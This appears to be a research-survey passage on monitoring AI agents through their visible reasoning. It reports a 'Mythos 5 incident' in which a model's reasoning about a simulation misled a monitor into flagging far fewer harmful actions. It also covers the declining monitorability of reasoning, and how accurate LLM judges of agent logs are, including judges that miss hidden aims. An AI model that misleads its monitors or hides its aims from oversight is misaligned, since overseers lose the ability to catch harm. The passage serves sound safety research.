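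In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. Given the transcript with the reasoning, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's statements about a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. In the research model's incident, by contrast, the system would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it. Visible reasoning is useful evidence on average, but it can mislead a reader who accepts it as a true account. An auditor could have one reader judge the actions before seeing the reasoning and then look into any disagreement.

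Agents' final answers can also become less informative. *Looped* language models pass their data through the same layers several times before producing each word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which more loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned what had influenced them, although the reasoning still did. As in the tests by Guan and colleagues, readers who saw only the actions and answers did much worse than those who saw the reasoning.

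The advantage of visible reasoning may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and others, studies how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were better at solving problems without written reasoning, as were models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both increase models' control over their reasoning. These abilities are only indirect measures of what an auditor could detect, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The British government institute UK AISI tested new models and reports in *How AI systems are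 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties making AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

This trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages models to preserve information about their eventual output in their reasoning. The method restored much of what readers could detect in models whose reasoning had become uninformative, and it also helped with models without this problem. But the developer has to apply it before the log is produced, so an auditor who receives a finished log cannot use it.

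### How well model judges agree with people

When there are thousands of long logs to audit, another language model will usually read the agent's visible reasoning. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, compared the judgements of such models with those of people. They used several language-model judges, each instructed to look for one kind of failure. For example, one judge assessed whether the agent's plan was good, and another assessed whether the agent followed it.

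The main test used 59 logs from a research assistant in which a manager agent plans and delegates searches. Human experts had marked 281 errors in these logs. Together, the specialised judges found 267 of them (95%) and pinpointed 241 (86%). A single judge looking for all the errors found at most 154 (55%) and pinpointed at most 138 (49%), even with a description of how the assistant worked.

The individual judges varied much more, as the table shows. Some errors belong to several categories. The last column compares the judge's rating of a whole log with a person's, on a three-level scale.

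| Judge | Errors marked by people | Errors found | Alarms that matched a marked error | Same rating as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of tools | 128 | 97% | 88% | 73% |
| Choice of tools | 104 | 97% | 65% | 87% |
| Efficiency | 119 | 93% | 76% | 36% |
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Following the plan | 65 | 89% | 52% | 86% |
| Quality of the plan | 14 | 71% | 37% | 70% |

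The judges did best on individual tool calls and worst on plan quality, where 17 of 27 alarms did not match an error that the experts had marked. The plan-quality figures are imprecise because the experts had marked only 14 such errors in the test. They had also overlooked some real errors, so some of the unmatched alarms were probably correct. But the plan-quality judge was also the least consistent when it rated the same log several times. More detailed instructions raised its consistency from 0.63 to 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement.

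The measured accuracy depends partly on who checks the judges. The judge for tool use found 97% of errors when people decided whether it had found them, but 79% when a language model made the same decision about the same instructions. All the judges were versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may be more accurate.

These results cover plan quality only where the agent had written down its plan. Jia and colleagues also tested the judges on logs from a coding agent and a data-analysis agent, but left out the ones for plan quality and plan adherence because neither log format contained explicit plans. Those judges evaluate a plan the agent has declared, which is easier than inferring one from its actions.

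The judges are also given the goal, so they don't have to infer it. One judge assesses whether the agent achieved what the user wanted, though the main results include no separate figures for it. An agent that completes the user's task while pursuing another aim could deserve full marks from this judge.
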